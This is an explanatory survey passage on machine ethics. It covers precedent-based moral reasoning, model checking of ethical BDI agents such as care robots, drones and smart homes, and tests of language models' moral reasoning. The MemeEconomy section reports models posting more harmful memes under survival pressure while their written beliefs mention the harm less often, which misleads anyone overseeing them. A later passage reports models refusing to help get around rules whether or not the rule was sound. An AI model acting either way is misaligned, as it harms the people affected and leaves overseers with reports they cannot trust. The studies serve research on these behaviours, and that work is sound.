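The same method could help the care robot with an open case such as {c, a}, in which a patient has made an informed refusal but her competence is in some doubt. One argument would favour ringing the nurse to have the patient assessed, which promotes her health. Another agent could object that this would make her feel watched in her own home, which harms her independence. If the person in charge ranks independence higher and decides to respect the refusal for reason {a}, that decision becomes a precedent.

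Values may also leave more than one option acceptable. In *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*, Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026) adapt a philosophical account of balancing reasons to explain when this happens and how an agent can then choose. They suggest their account could also apply to judges' discretionary decisions, such as those about child custody.

### Ethics without a court

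Lower-court judges must follow a higher court's precedent even when they think it was a mistake, because the law gives the higher court authority over them. Moral decisions don't seem to work like this. If the nurse was wrong about Mr Castell, her earlier decision gives nobody a reason to repeat the mistake with Mrs Adler. Bench-Capon and Atkinson, who also apply their account of legal argument to other fields, note that many of those fields have no binding precedents.

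*Defeasible Case-Based Reasoning in Ethics*, a July 2026 presentation at Ruhr University Bochum, models a precedent in ethics as support for an argument that other arguments can defeat. The model uses a sequent calculus, a system of rules for deriving conclusions from premises, to generate presumptive arguments from precedents. It treats conflicts between these arguments as attacks and uses Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory of argumentation to determine which arguments a rational agent should accept.

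Dung's theory allows several standards of acceptance. One of them, the *grounded semantics*, begins with the arguments that nothing attacks. It then adds every argument that these defend, by attacking all its attackers, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) uses this standard in a program that treats each stored case as an argument and lets exceptional cases attack more ordinary ones. The care robot might store three such arguments:

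- **Default:** respect the refusal.
- **Case 1:** serious harm is near, so override. This attacks the default.
- **Case 2:** serious harm is near but a delay is tolerable, so respect the refusal. This attacks case 1.

Suppose a new patient is in serious danger and no delay is tolerable. Case 2 is irrelevant to her, so her case attacks it. Nothing attacks her case, which therefore defends case 1 against its only attacker. The robot accepts case 1, rejects the default and overrides the refusal. If a delay is tolerable, case 2 is relevant and nothing attacks it, so it defeats case 1 and the default stands. If the case base held two cases with the same facts and opposite verdicts, each would attack the other, and the grounded semantics would accept neither unless another argument defeated one of them.

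The same case base can support both presumptive and conclusive arguments. A chapter in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) contains two examples from trade-secrets law. In *Yokana*, competitors could have discovered the plaintiff's secret by taking the product apart, and the plaintiff lost. Citing that case gives only a presumptive argument for the defendant. In *American Precision*, the secret could be discovered in the same way, but the defendant knew that the information was confidential, and the plaintiff won. In the chapter's model, these two factors together give a conclusive argument for the plaintiff. An ethical agent could draw the same distinction and ask a person whenever it has only a presumptive argument.

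A defeasible precedent can also lose its force when people change their minds. *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* describes how ethicists use cases to make their beliefs consistent. Their intuitions about particular cases give them defeasible reasons for belief. A nurse who overrode Mr Castell but now feels that she should respect Mrs Adler's refusal might look for a relevant difference between the patients, such as his confusion about the year. If she finds none, she may conclude that her first decision was wrong. Under Horty's model, the later decision must fit the earlier one unless somebody has the power to overrule it. Horty and Bench-Capon mention overruling but leave it out of their account.

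This is a good objection to binding precedents as a theory of what is right, but a weaker one to using them to control a machine. Unlike a private citizen working out what to believe, the care robot works for an organisation that can appoint a panel, give the panel's decisions authority and let the panel overrule them. Staff and patients also benefit if they can predict what the robot will do, and a robot that must either follow a nurse's decision or cite a relevant difference is easier to predict than one that may decide the nurse was mistaken.

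The defeasible model also needs a rule about whose objections can defeat a precedent. If Mrs Adler's nephew tells the robot that the decision about Mr Castell was wrong, he has given it an argument against the precedent. Somebody has to specify whether his objection is enough to defeat the precedent or whether the objection must come from a nurse.

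## Can an ethical BDI agent be proved to follow its moral rules?

Suppose the care robot has a rule that it must ring the nurse if Mrs Adler refuses her tablet twice. Watching the robot for twenty mornings shows only what it did on those mornings. *Model checking* uses a program to check whether a stated property holds in every run that a model of the agent allows. If the property fails, the program returns a run in which it fails, called a counterexample.

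### Checking every run

The robot's rule could be written as

□(B(refused twice) → ◇D(ring nurse))

where □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", B(x) means that the agent believes x, and D(x) means that it has tried to do x. The checker runs the robot's program up to a point where it takes in information, and supplies one possible combination of perceptions. When the program finishes or reaches a state the checker has already examined, the checker goes back to the last perception and supplies a different combination. Three yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether she refused, whether she is lucid and whether the nurse is reachable, give eight combinations each time the robot looks.

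With the three plans from the first example, the robot can break this rule. If the nurse can't be reached, the plan for ringing her can't start, so the robot records the refusal and leaves. The designer can add a plan for ringing someone else or weaken the rule.

Dennis and colleagues developed this method for BDI agents that control machines such as satellites and cars. Proving that nothing bad ever happens (□¬bad) would require a model of the world around the machine. They instead prove that the agent always believes that nothing bad happens (□B¬bad), so it never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. Because the checker supplies every combination of perceptions, the designer doesn't have to predict how the world will behave. But the guarantee covers only the agent's decisions, so if the robot wrongly believes that Mrs Adler swallowed her tablets, it rings no one and still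 obeys its rule.

The usual tool is Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which can check the code the agent will run. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends it for BDI agents written in the language Gwendolen. The check runs offline, so it doesn't slow the agent down in use.

### Ranking the wrongs

A rule such as "never harm anyone or damage anything" can't guide an aircraft when every option breaks it. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, designed a BDI language called Ethan for this situation. They assume that an unmanned aircraft's ordinary plans are ethical and have been verified against the Rules of the Air. Ethical reasoning starts only when the agent has no plan for its goal or has tried one that didn't work. The agent then requests new plans from an external planner, each labelled with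 the ethical concerns it might violate.

The agent compares these plans using an *ethical policy*, a ranking of concerns by how bad it is to violate them. The general policy puts harming people first, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft itself and damaging property. Each phase of flight has its own version with more specific concerns. In effect, the agent compares two plans like this:

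1. It looks at the worst violation in each plan and prefers the plan whose worst violation ranks lower.
2. If these rank equally, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at that rank.
3. If the numbers are also equal, it moves down to the next rank. Plans that never differ are equally ethical.

In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail while it is lining up for take-off. Rank 4 is the worst.

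| Route | What the aircraft might damage or hit | Ranks violated |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Itself and the runway lights | 1 and 2 |
| Turn right | Itself and a member of staff | 1 and 3 |
| Straight on | A manned aircraft | 4 |

The agent turns left. In another scenario, an aircraft approaches head-on, and the policy treats breaking the Rules of the Air as less serious than any collision. The scenarios came from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot.

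Under this policy, no number of lesser wrongs can outweigh a graver one. The policy also ignores how serious or likely any one violation is. A slight risk of brushing against the staff member counts the same as a certainty of killing him, so the agent would wreck the aircraft and a row of lights to avoid either.

The same four researchers published a fuller study in 2016. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe its emergency-landing scenario, in which an aircraft has four possible landing sites. Landing in an empty field violates no ethical concern. Landing on an empty public road or in a field with power lines violates the concern about property, and landing in a field with people violates the concern about harming people. The model checker tried every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road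 only if no empty field is available.

Four sites give only 15 combinations with at least one site available, so a person could work out the right answers by hand. The checker shows that the program reaches those answers. The policy also can't distinguish between the road and the power lines, although landing near the power lines might damage other aircraft on the ground.

The main property the researchers checked is that the agent violates a concern only when none of its other plans is more ethical. "More ethical" here means more ethical according to the policy, which may be wrong. For example, the printed code for the brake failure gives the manned aircraft rank 1 and the agent's own aircraft rank 4, the reverse of the ranks in the text. By the paper's definition, an agent with those ranks would drive straight at the manned aircraft and still pass the check, because it would have chosen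 the least bad option under its policy. The reversed ranks are presumably a slip in the listing, since the agent is reported to turn left.

### A robot that predicts consequences

Ethan's "planner" was a stand-in that the programmers wrote for each scenario, including the ethical labels. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, had a robot predict the consequences itself. They put two NAO robots in an arena measuring 3 by 2.5 metres, with one robot playing a human. The arena also held two objects, one of them designated as dangerous. About once a second, an ethical layer in the other robot went through these steps:

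1. **Simulate.** For each task that the robot's controller suggests, the layer predicts where both robots will go. It assumes that the "human" is walking straight towards an object and doesn't know which one is dangerous.
2. **Look for alternatives.** If the human would get too close to danger under every suggested task, the layer adds three new tasks, each of which sends the robot to a different point on the human's path.
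3. **Choose.** A BDI module compares the tasks by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, putting the human's safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own safety.
4. **Record.** The layer logs its beliefs, comparisons and choice for anyone who later investigates.

Bremner and colleagues chose Asimov's laws as a familiar ethical code for testing and don't recommend them for real robots. They ran five experiments and report one representative trial of each. The robot avoided the dangerous object unless the human ordered it to go there, in which case it obeyed. When the human headed for danger, the robot set aside its own goal or the order it had been given and moved to block the human. The simulation's estimates of walking times were inaccurate, so in some trials the robot arrived from the side instead of waiting on the path. It still stopped the human because it kept replanning.

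They then checked the BDI module with AJPF, and the search grew very quickly with the number of tasks.

| What the checker covered | States | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three tasks, with any results for the comparisons | Unknown | Stopped after a week |
| Three tasks, with consistent comparisons only | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

"Consistent" means that if the first task is better than the second and the second is better than the third, the first is also better than the third. Without this assumption, the checker also supplies circular results, for which the program finds no best task and chooses nothing. The assumption is reasonable for distances and walking times, but the proof now depends on it. Bremner and colleagues point to a method for generating a monitor from such assumptions. The monitor checks whether they hold while the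 robot is in use and can react if they don't.

The researchers consider it enough to check the module with three tasks because the layer adds exactly three when the human is in danger. In the rescue trials, however, the module compared five tasks, the three new ones and the controller's original two. The result probably extends to five tasks, since the module compares them in pairs, but the checker didn't verify this.

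Someone also has to check that the formulas express the intended rules. The formula for Asimov's first law is supposed to mean that the robot never picks a task that puts the human in more danger than the alternative. As printed, it swaps the two tasks and forbids the robot from picking the safer one. This is probably another misprint, but a checker can't detect that a formula differs from what its user meant.

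### Governors with several sources of evidence

The ethical layer is a kind of *ethical governor*, a separate component that checks proposed actions and blocks or replaces unacceptable ones. Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech built the first for autonomous weapons. It collected evidence about a proposed attack and vetoed the attack if it broke a prohibition or left an obligation unmet. A governor that can only veto cannot prevent harm caused by doing nothing, so Bremner and colleagues let theirs add tasks.

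Dennis and Fisher (2018) argue in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that a governor also needs different ways of gathering evidence. A simulation can predict that someone will walk into danger, but is much less useful for detecting whether a robot is about to invade her privacy or override her wishes. They propose a set of *evidential reasoners*, each responsible for one ethical feature of the situation, and an *arbiter* that decides from their reports. For Mrs Adler, one reasoner might estimate the harm of a missed dose from her records, while another checks whether she understands the risk. Their own example is a home robot that makes sure a smoker knows the dangers and then leaves him alone. Programmers have since built similar governors in the BDI language Jason, using utilitarian rules in one case study and a logic of obligations in another.

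This division makes verification easier because a checker can test the arbiter on every combination of reports without modelling how each reasoner reached its conclusion. But producing the reports may be the harder part. Dennis and Fisher found that the systems in the case studies they surveyed either gathered evidence in very simple ways or were given it.

A governor may also lack the power to enforce its decision. *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, by Alves, Dennis and Fisher, describes an ethical agent that advises the agent driving a car. It gives 10 points to a plan that keeps other road users safe, 10 to one that keeps the passengers safe, and 9 to one that respects the traffic rules. In one example, a pedestrian hurries across a junction while the car has a green light. With no car behind, braking scores 10 and driving on scores 9, so the ethical agent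 recommends braking. With a car close behind, both plans score 10, and the ethical agent tells the human driver to take over.

The driving agent can reject any recommendation, so proving that the ethical agent always recommends braking would not prove that the car brakes. Handing control to the human driver is also a doubtful solution when a pedestrian is already on the road, because the car may hit the pedestrian before the driver understands the situation. Alves and colleagues had not yet implemented the design, but they planned to write it in Gwendolen and check it with AJPF.

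### A house that would not evacuate

A verified agent can go wrong because it lacks a plan as well as because it has false beliefs. Ethan's agent compares only the routes it receives, so if nobody has included the option of shutting down the engine, it will turn left into the lights and still pass verification.

An agent's moral rules may also be wrong without anyone noticing. Dennis and Fisher found this problem in a smart home that followed the principle of double effect, which forbids using a harm as a means. The house could turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity.

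When a fire broke out at night, the house should have done both. But people needed light to get out, so the lights were a harm that served as a means to safety. The principle of double effect therefore forbade them, and nobody could leave. Doing both had a total value of 9, but double effect forbids using a harm as a means even when the total value is positive.

The program applied the principle correctly. Dennis and Fisher doubt that most people who approved the values would have spotted the problem, and they and their colleagues couldn't agree on how to fix it. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further effect of the lights being on. The cost then becomes a side effect, and the house may evacuate. It seems odd that anyone's life should depend on where the designer places the cost of electricity in the causal chain.

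They conclude that designers should check both that the program follows its ethical theory and that it does the right thing in particular scenarios, such as always evacuating in a fire, by day or night. Checking scenarios can expose a bad ranking or a badly applied principle, but only in scenarios that somebody thinks of, and it requires people to agree on the right answer.

### Moral values that change

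Users may want to change an agent's values after its designer has checked it. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues address this in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* with a smart-home agent called Juno, which adjusts its default values to the context. For example, being able to see is normally worth 10 points, but 0 at night, when people are asleep. Two contexts that can apply together mustn't give the same outcome different values, much as Horty's courts mustn't rank the same reasons in opposite ways.

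The researchers checked two versions of the agent, one utilitarian and one based on Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. The Kantian version won't switch on a games console to keep noisy children quiet while a parent watches television. It will do so while a parent wraps their Christmas presents, because the children benefit from that goal. (The Kantian rule only vetoes actions, so this version uses the utilitarian calculation to choose among those that remain.)

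For both versions, AJPF proved that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually tries to evacuate the house. The proof covers every sequence of the contexts the designers wrote. If a user adds a context or changes a value, somebody has to run the check again. If the change could stop the agent from trying to evacuate the house, the check would produce a counterexample showing the user a situation in which this happens.

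### What new cases do to a proof

None of these agents stores cases, so what follows is an inference from how the proofs work. The Casuist BDI-Agent adds a case to its memory after every action, and each new case can change what it does next. A proof about the agent may therefore not hold after it adds another case.

A new case can lead the robot to act wrongly even if the case itself records nothing wrong. Suppose a patient who has trouble swallowing asks for her tablet to be crushed into her porridge. The nurse agrees, and the care robot stores the case as a success. The next morning, Mrs Adler refuses her tablet. The robot matches the breakfast, the hour and the untouched tablet to the stored case, and crushes the tablet into her porridge. A check run before that case was stored could not have found the problem, because the robot had no precedent for covert medication.

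One option is to verify the robot again after each new case. This may be practical if the check takes a minute, but Bremner and colleagues' checks with three tasks took about three days per property. At that speed, verification would never catch up with a robot that stored a case every morning. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) notes that model checkers could not yet handle dynamic change in real time. The robot could instead set new cases aside until they passed verification, or run a quicker check. Dennis and Fisher suggest that an agent that learns its users' values could test itself against standard scenarios while running and flag any result that contradicts standard ethics. This would catch the porridge case only if one of the scenarios included a patient who had refused her tablet.

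Freezing the case base is simpler. The proof then stays valid as long as nobody changes the program, and the organisation can release a new, checked set of cases every few months. Between releases the robot can't learn from its mistakes, so it may repeat one the day after the nurse corrects it.

The designer could also prove a limit that holds whatever cases the robot stores. She would put a fixed rule between the retrieved case and the robot's commitment to a plan, such as a rule against secretly giving patients medicine they have refused. The checker can treat the case base like a camera, as a source that might supply anything. It tries every action a case could suggest with every set of beliefs the rule consults. If the rule blocks every forbidden action in these tests, it will also block any that a future case suggests. The number of suggestions to test depends on how many actions the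 robot has, not how many cases it collects.

This works only if a stored case can't add a new action, change the rule or alter the beliefs that the rule depends on. The robot also has to apply the rule when it reuses a case. If it checked cases only when storing them, it would accept the porridge case, because the first patient had asked for porridge and nobody deceived her.

A robot can satisfy a limit of this kind by doing nothing, so the designer would also want to prove that it does something useful when the rule blocks a suggestion, such as trying to ring the nurse. Even then, most of the robot's behaviour would depend on its cases and fall outside the two proofs. Both would still hold if the robot had learned to offer Mrs Adler the tablet every ten minutes until she gave in.

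## Do these designs work in agents built on language models?

So far the care robot has depended on people to code its cases and write its plans by hand. A language model could process Mrs Adler's own words. Researchers have adapted both older designs to such models. Some collect judged cases to guide a model's answers, and others have a model write down its beliefs, desires and intentions when it acts.

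### A case repository

Developers often steer language models with general policies. In constitutional AI, for example, they train a model with feedback based on a written list of principles. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed supplementing such principles with a collection of judged cases. It illustrated the process with an AI system that people ask for legal advice.

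1. **Collect seed cases.** They gathered 33 questions, many of them from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a free mobile game asks what legal strategy to adopt. The game has millions of American users, and the company sells their data and shows them adverts.
2. **Ask experts what matters.** In six online workshops, 20 people with legal training discussed which kinds of reply would be appropriate: a content warning, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice, a specific answer that cites laws, or a follow-up question. Their reasons supplied the *dimensions* of each case. For the game, these included whether children play it and whether the advertisers also collect data.
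3. **Generate variants.** GPT-4 rewrites a case along one dimension at a time. In three versions of the game case, the advertisers collect no data, collect data but keep it to themselves, or share it with the company.
4. **Ask the public.** Crowd workers rate each kind of reply from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is and how likely it is to harm them or other people who ask. They can also correct variants that make no sense.

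The model would then use the judged cases as precedents for new questions. Because the cases are stored outside the model, a community could move them to another model or replace them with its own.

Generating variants is a useful addition to the older methods. If people approve of a specific answer when only adults play the game but not when children do, the designers have evidence that the players' ages matter. Guarini also recommended comparing cases that differ in one respect.

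However, the ratings come without reasons, and in Horty's model reasons give precedents much of their force. Crowd workers may also approve of a confident legal answer that is wrong. Feng and colleagues add that cases on which people have no firm view may make poor precedents. If the designers leave those cases out, the repository will offer less guidance on the questions where a model most needs it.

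### What agreement on a case settles

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares language models to judges. A judge extends the patterns in earlier decisions to a new dispute, and a model extends the patterns in its training data to a new prompt. Sometimes several answers fit the past equally well. The judge then turns to considerations such as justice or policy, and developers try to give models values such as helpfulness and fairness for the same purpose. (Caputo wrote the essay in 2024 and has since begun working with the researchers behind case repositories.)

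Caputo draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people accept the same decision without accepting the same theory behind it. The commission that Jonsen and Toulmin worked with reached agreements of this kind about medical research. The idea is attractive for a model whose users hold many different moral views, because they might agree on many of its replies even if they couldn't agree on a constitution.

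Such an agreement may not extend to the next case. Suppose two nurses agree that the robot mustn't hide Mrs Adler's tablet in her porridge. One objects to the deceit, while the other worries that crushing the tablet will change how the drug works. The next patient refuses a liquid medicine that is safe to mix into tea. The nurses now disagree about whether the robot may hide it, and their earlier verdict doesn't settle the question because it fits both views. Somebody has to choose between the two rules, and Caputo acknowledges that this raises the question of whose values to use.

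The comparison with judges is also imperfect because a model's training data mixes good decisions with bad ones, and most of the people who wrote it had no authority to make binding decisions. A judge, by contrast, knows which courts can bind her and publishes her reasons for later judges to use.

A model that follows precedents should at least favour an option more as the reason for it gets stronger. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes a test of this by his research group. The researchers wrote 100 sets of seven statements. Within each set, every statement had more of some favourable feature than the one before. Models then chose between each statement and 30 others, 20 times per pair, so the researchers could check whether they picked a statement more often as the feature increased.

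The best models kept to this order 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 10% for a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. When the researchers checked the order of the statements within each set, the models' judgements of which reason was stronger matched it about 97% of the time, but their choices didn't always reflect those judgements. With only 20 choices per pair, some of the reversals may be due to chance. Lazar doesn't expect such forced choices to predict what a model would do in practice.

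### Stored intentions and written ones

Agiollo and Omicini count some language-model agents as BDI-like even if their designers never mention beliefs, because text describing the agent's situation can serve as its store of beliefs. Ricci and colleagues use the term *eliminativism* for the tendency to drop beliefs, desires and intentions from a design because a language model performs well without them. Agiollo and Omicini warn against this tendency because they think it makes complex systems harder to engineer properly.

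A designer can also use BDI terms without building the mechanism they describe. Suppose the robot's language model writes "Intention: ring the nurse", and the robot performs whatever action the model writes next. If that action is "offer the tablet again", nothing prevents it, because the stated intention is only more text for the model to read. In a BDI program, the stored intention would start the plan for ringing the nurse. One way to tell the two designs apart is to change the recorded intention by hand and see whether the robot acts differently.

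A language model can still be useful inside a real BDI agent. For instance, it could turn the remark "these make me dizzy" into a belief, while ordinary code selects and runs the plan. A model checker could then test that code with every belief the language model might supply.

### Posting memes to survive

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) had language models write out their beliefs, desires and intentions in a simulated market. The models earned karma points by posting memes on an imitation of Reddit. In each round, a model read a news article and a discussion about a real event, looked at several memes, and picked one to post and a community to post it in.

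The model explains its choice in a fixed format. Under "belief" it summarises the event, the audience's reaction and the memes that fit. Under "desire" it states whether its priority is karma, ethics or low risk. Under "intention" it names the meme and the community. The simulation posts that meme, but the format doesn't commit the model to anything in later rounds.

Some of the memes are labeled harmful because they contain slurs, mock people's disability or religion, present invented claims about public figures as fact, or call for violence. The models don't see these labels, but their prompt includes a warning that an edgy or offensive meme has a 30% chance of being removed, which reduces karma. Sakib and colleagues compared two conditions.

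| | Normal | Survival pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Grow from 15,000 to 25,000 karma | Reach 50,000 karma |
| Elimination | None | Below 10,000 karma |
| Reported position | The model's current balance and results | Below the starting balance, after a run of losses |
| Advice | Balance karma against the risk of removal | Cautious play caused the losses, so earn far more each round to survive |

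All ten models chose harmful memes more often under pressure. The last column gives the share of harmful choices for which the model's "belief" section mentioned harm or risk.

| Model | Harmful choices, normal → pressure | Harm or risk mentioned, normal → pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% → 44% | 58% → 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26% → 45% | 100% → 46% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39% → 61% | 100% → 43% |
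| Mistral Small | 31% → 38% | 78% → 36% |
| Mistral Large | 38% → 55% | 55% → 31% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31% → 58% | 100% → 90% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% → 57% | 80% → 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% → 45% | 100% → 53% |
| Gemma3-12B | 79% → 90% | 27% → 19% |
| Gemma3-27B | 72% → 85% | 29% → 39% |
| Average | 43% → 58% | 73% → 47% |

The models' rate of harmful choices was higher from the start and showed no clear trend over the rounds, even as their losses grew.

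In a follow-up with three models and 33 events, Sakib and colleagues tested each part of the pressure separately. Telling the models to pursue karma aggressively did not increase harmful choices, and neither did threatening language or a higher target. Adding an elimination rule in calm language raised the rate of harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%.

The harmful memes were a bad bet. A meme with a base value of *b* earns 6*b* in the right community, while a harmful meme loses 4*b* if moderators remove it. The expected return on a harmful meme is therefore

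0.7 × 6*b* − 0.3 × 4*b* = 3*b*

which is half the return on a harmless meme with the same base value. Harmful memes had slightly higher base values on average, but in all 98 events the best of them still had a lower expected return than the best funny, harmless one. The models knew the chance of removal but not these payoffs, so they couldn't do the full calculation.

When Sakib and colleagues sorted 380 of the "harmful" choices by hand, they judged 152 genuinely harmful and 228 edgy. The main results don't separate the two kinds, so part of the increase under pressure may be tasteless jokes.

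They also conclude that punishment doesn't deter the models, because 63.3% of choices after a removal were harmful, compared with 34.5% of other choices. This comparison is misleading because models that post many harmful memes have more posts removed, so they account for more of the rounds after a removal, whether or not punishment changes what they do. In a better test, raising the stated chance of removal from 30% to 50% did not reduce harmful choices.

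### What the written beliefs reveal

Sakib and colleagues treat the BDI text as evidence of what a model reports when it has to justify a choice, not of what goes on inside it. A test without the BDI format supports this caution. When they asked only for a meme and a community, pressure still raised harmful choices by 15.6 points for GPT-5.1, compared with 21.7 with the format, and by 18.8 points for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 18.7. These models behaved much as before, whereas a true BDI agent couldn't act without its intentions.

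The measure of acknowledgement is crude. A program searches the "belief" section for about 30 words, including "offensive", "risk" and "removal", so a section that mentions only the risk of losing karma can count as acknowledging harm. The program also matches parts of words, so "Taliban" counts because it contains "ban". Its results agreed only moderately with the judgements of three language models on 130 of the sections (a score of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

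The counts may also be small. GPT-5.1's percentages exactly match 9 and 14 harmful choices in 23 rounds. If those were the real counts, its acknowledgements fell from 9 of 9 to 6 of 14.

Two further tests support the finding. When models saw 92 of the memes without the market or karma, they called 81 of them harmful. In the market under pressure, they acknowledged harm in only 49 of the same memes. In the second test, three models advised a client instead of playing for themselves. The share of their harmful choices in which they mentioned harm or risk rose by an average of 12.6 points, but they also recommended harmful memes more often, by 9.1 points.

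If Mrs Adler's nurse oversees an ordinary BDI agent by reading its log, she sees the data the agent used to select its plan, whereas a language model that writes its beliefs on request gives her only a justification. That justification may omit a harm when causing it would best serve the model's goal.

### A checker trained on past choices

Sakib and colleagues used the records of these choices to train MemeAgent, a small language model that decides whether to allow or block a post. Each of its 2,290 training examples contained a meme, the agent's BDI text, the community's rules and the correct decision. MemeAgent learned from decided cases but, like Guarini's network, can't cite one as a precedent.

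On events not in its training data, MemeAgent made the right decision 97.5% of the time. Three larger models without this training scored between 63% and 74%. But MemeAgent's input also included the meme's category, and the correct decision was "block" whenever that category was "harmful", so it may just have learned to read the label. Sakib and colleagues leave a test without the label for future work. On two outside collections of memes, MemeAgent scored 78% and 58%, compared with 56% and 32% for GPT-5.1.

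The 81 memes out of 92 suggest another design, in which a model with no stake in the market assesses each meme on its own and ordinary code blocks those it labels harmful. Cointe and colleagues' trader also labels an action before committing to it. A designer would first have to test how many harmless memes this design would block.

The judge's accuracy may also depend on what else it reads. When GPT-5.1 checked posts along with the agents' BDI text, it caught only a third of the harmful ones. That check didn't use the same 92 memes, so the comparison doesn't prove that the agents' justifications misled GPT-5.1. A designer could test this by withholding the justifications from the judge.

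### Noticing what matters

A language model can't find the right precedent if it overlooks the feature that makes the precedent relevant. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested whether irrelevant material makes models miss such features. They asked eight models to list everything morally relevant in 1,000 short cases, then asked again after adding an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat.

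They compared the lists using embeddings. Depending on the model, lists from unrelated cases had an average similarity of 0.57 to 0.69, while lists from the same case with and without the added material averaged 0.80 to 0.86. A much smaller model, included as a check, often scored no higher than unrelated cases would. The added material often changed how many features the eight models listed, but apparently not what the lists were about.

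This method can miss the loss of one crucial feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of Mrs Adler's case, and the extra material makes it omit that she is lucid. If nine features still match at 0.86 and the closest substitute for the missing one scores 0.60, the average is 0.83, which would pass as stable. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also score well by giving the same generic list every time. The cases were also fairly easy, because the researchers favoured those with the clearest moral vocabulary.

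*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compares philosophers' lists of the points a good analysis of a moral case should cover with lists that 11 models wrote for the same cases. In 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers, 5,748 points appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 only in the philosophers'. That is about five extra points per list for the models and two for the philosophers. Many of the models' additions concerned practical wisdom or the limits of what anyone could know.

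The count doesn't show which points were important, and another language model, GPT-5.4, classified the points as unique or not. The models did well overall but missed about two of the philosopher's points per case, and one of those could be the point that separates two precedents. Lazar, who took part in both studies, concludes that models now match or beat people at finding the morally relevant features of written cases.

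Finding the features doesn't guarantee a stable choice. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short texts before moral choices, describing, for example, a picnic or a foul smell. In clear-cut cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts made Llama 3.2 3B over 30% less likely on average to choose the action that followed a moral rule. Pleasant and neutral texts also made this model less likely to choose that action, so much of the drop probably came from adding any text at all.

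That study used small models for three of its four model families. The texts also affected the fourth, GPT-4.1, in clear-cut cases, but had no reliable effect on its judgements of other people's conduct. Kilov and colleagues used the same texts with newer models and found that the models' lists of features stayed much the same. A model might list the same features and still choose differently, but the two studies can't show this because they tested different models.

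Kilov and colleagues also told their models to look for moral features, but the care robot will get no such instruction at breakfast. Lazar describes a study closer to this situation. Users asked for help getting round a rule, and the models had to recognise whether the rule was unjust or absurd, or whether there was good reason for an exception. GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved to be followed, and Grok helped in both cases. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two cases apart, though they also defended some bad rules. Lazar attributes these failures to the models' training to obey rules, not to a lack of ability.

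He also points out that whoever reduces a real situation to a few hundred words has already made most of the decisions about what matters. His group has begun testing models on video, with 190 labelled clips, but doesn't yet draw firm conclusions. He suggests another test, in which a model would monitor the logs of real agents to see whether it could find, without help, a morally relevant event that researchers already know is there.

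## How far can moral reasoning by analogy be trusted?

Finding Mr Brandt's case helps with Mrs Adler's only if a verdict on one patient is a reason to treat another the same way. Philosophers and legal theorists have questioned that assumption for decades. They object to the method itself, so better software alone won't answer their objections, though some designs handle them better than others.

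### Similar in what respect?

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, Nelson Goodman (1972) imagines three glasses. The first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water turned bright red by a drop of vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but to a thirsty person the first and third are more alike.

Counting shared properties doesn't show which comparison is right. If every possible grouping of things counts as a property, any two things in a world of *n* things share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties. In a world containing only Mrs Adler, Mr Brandt and Mr Castell, Mrs Adler belongs to two groups with Mr Brandt: the pair of them, and all three. She also belongs to two with Mr Castell. By this count, the care robot has no more reason to ask about a later dose, which solved Mr Brandt's problem, than to override Mrs Adler's refusal, as the nurse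 overrode Mr Castell's. Goodman considers counting only the important properties, but objects that importance changes with context and interest.

The best reply is that nobody compares things in every respect, and that a model of similarity can include the context. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a formula for comparing two things *a* and *b* with the sets of features *A* and *B*:

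s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A \ B) − β f(B \ A)

The function f gives the total weight of a set of features. Shared features raise the score, and features belonging to only one of the two things lower it. Suppose the robot describes this morning by six features: a refusal, a drug, a side effect, Mrs Adler, her flat and eight o'clock. It compares this morning with the time she refused breakfast and with the afternoon Mr Brandt refused his painkiller in his own room. Let θ be 1, and let α and β each be ½.

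| Stored case | Features shared with this morning | Score if every feature weighs 1 | Score if person, place and time weigh 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Adler's breakfast | Refusal, Mrs Adler, her flat, eight o'clock | 4 − 1 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Mr Brandt's painkiller | Refusal, drug, side effect | 3 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 | 3 − 0 − 0 = 3 |

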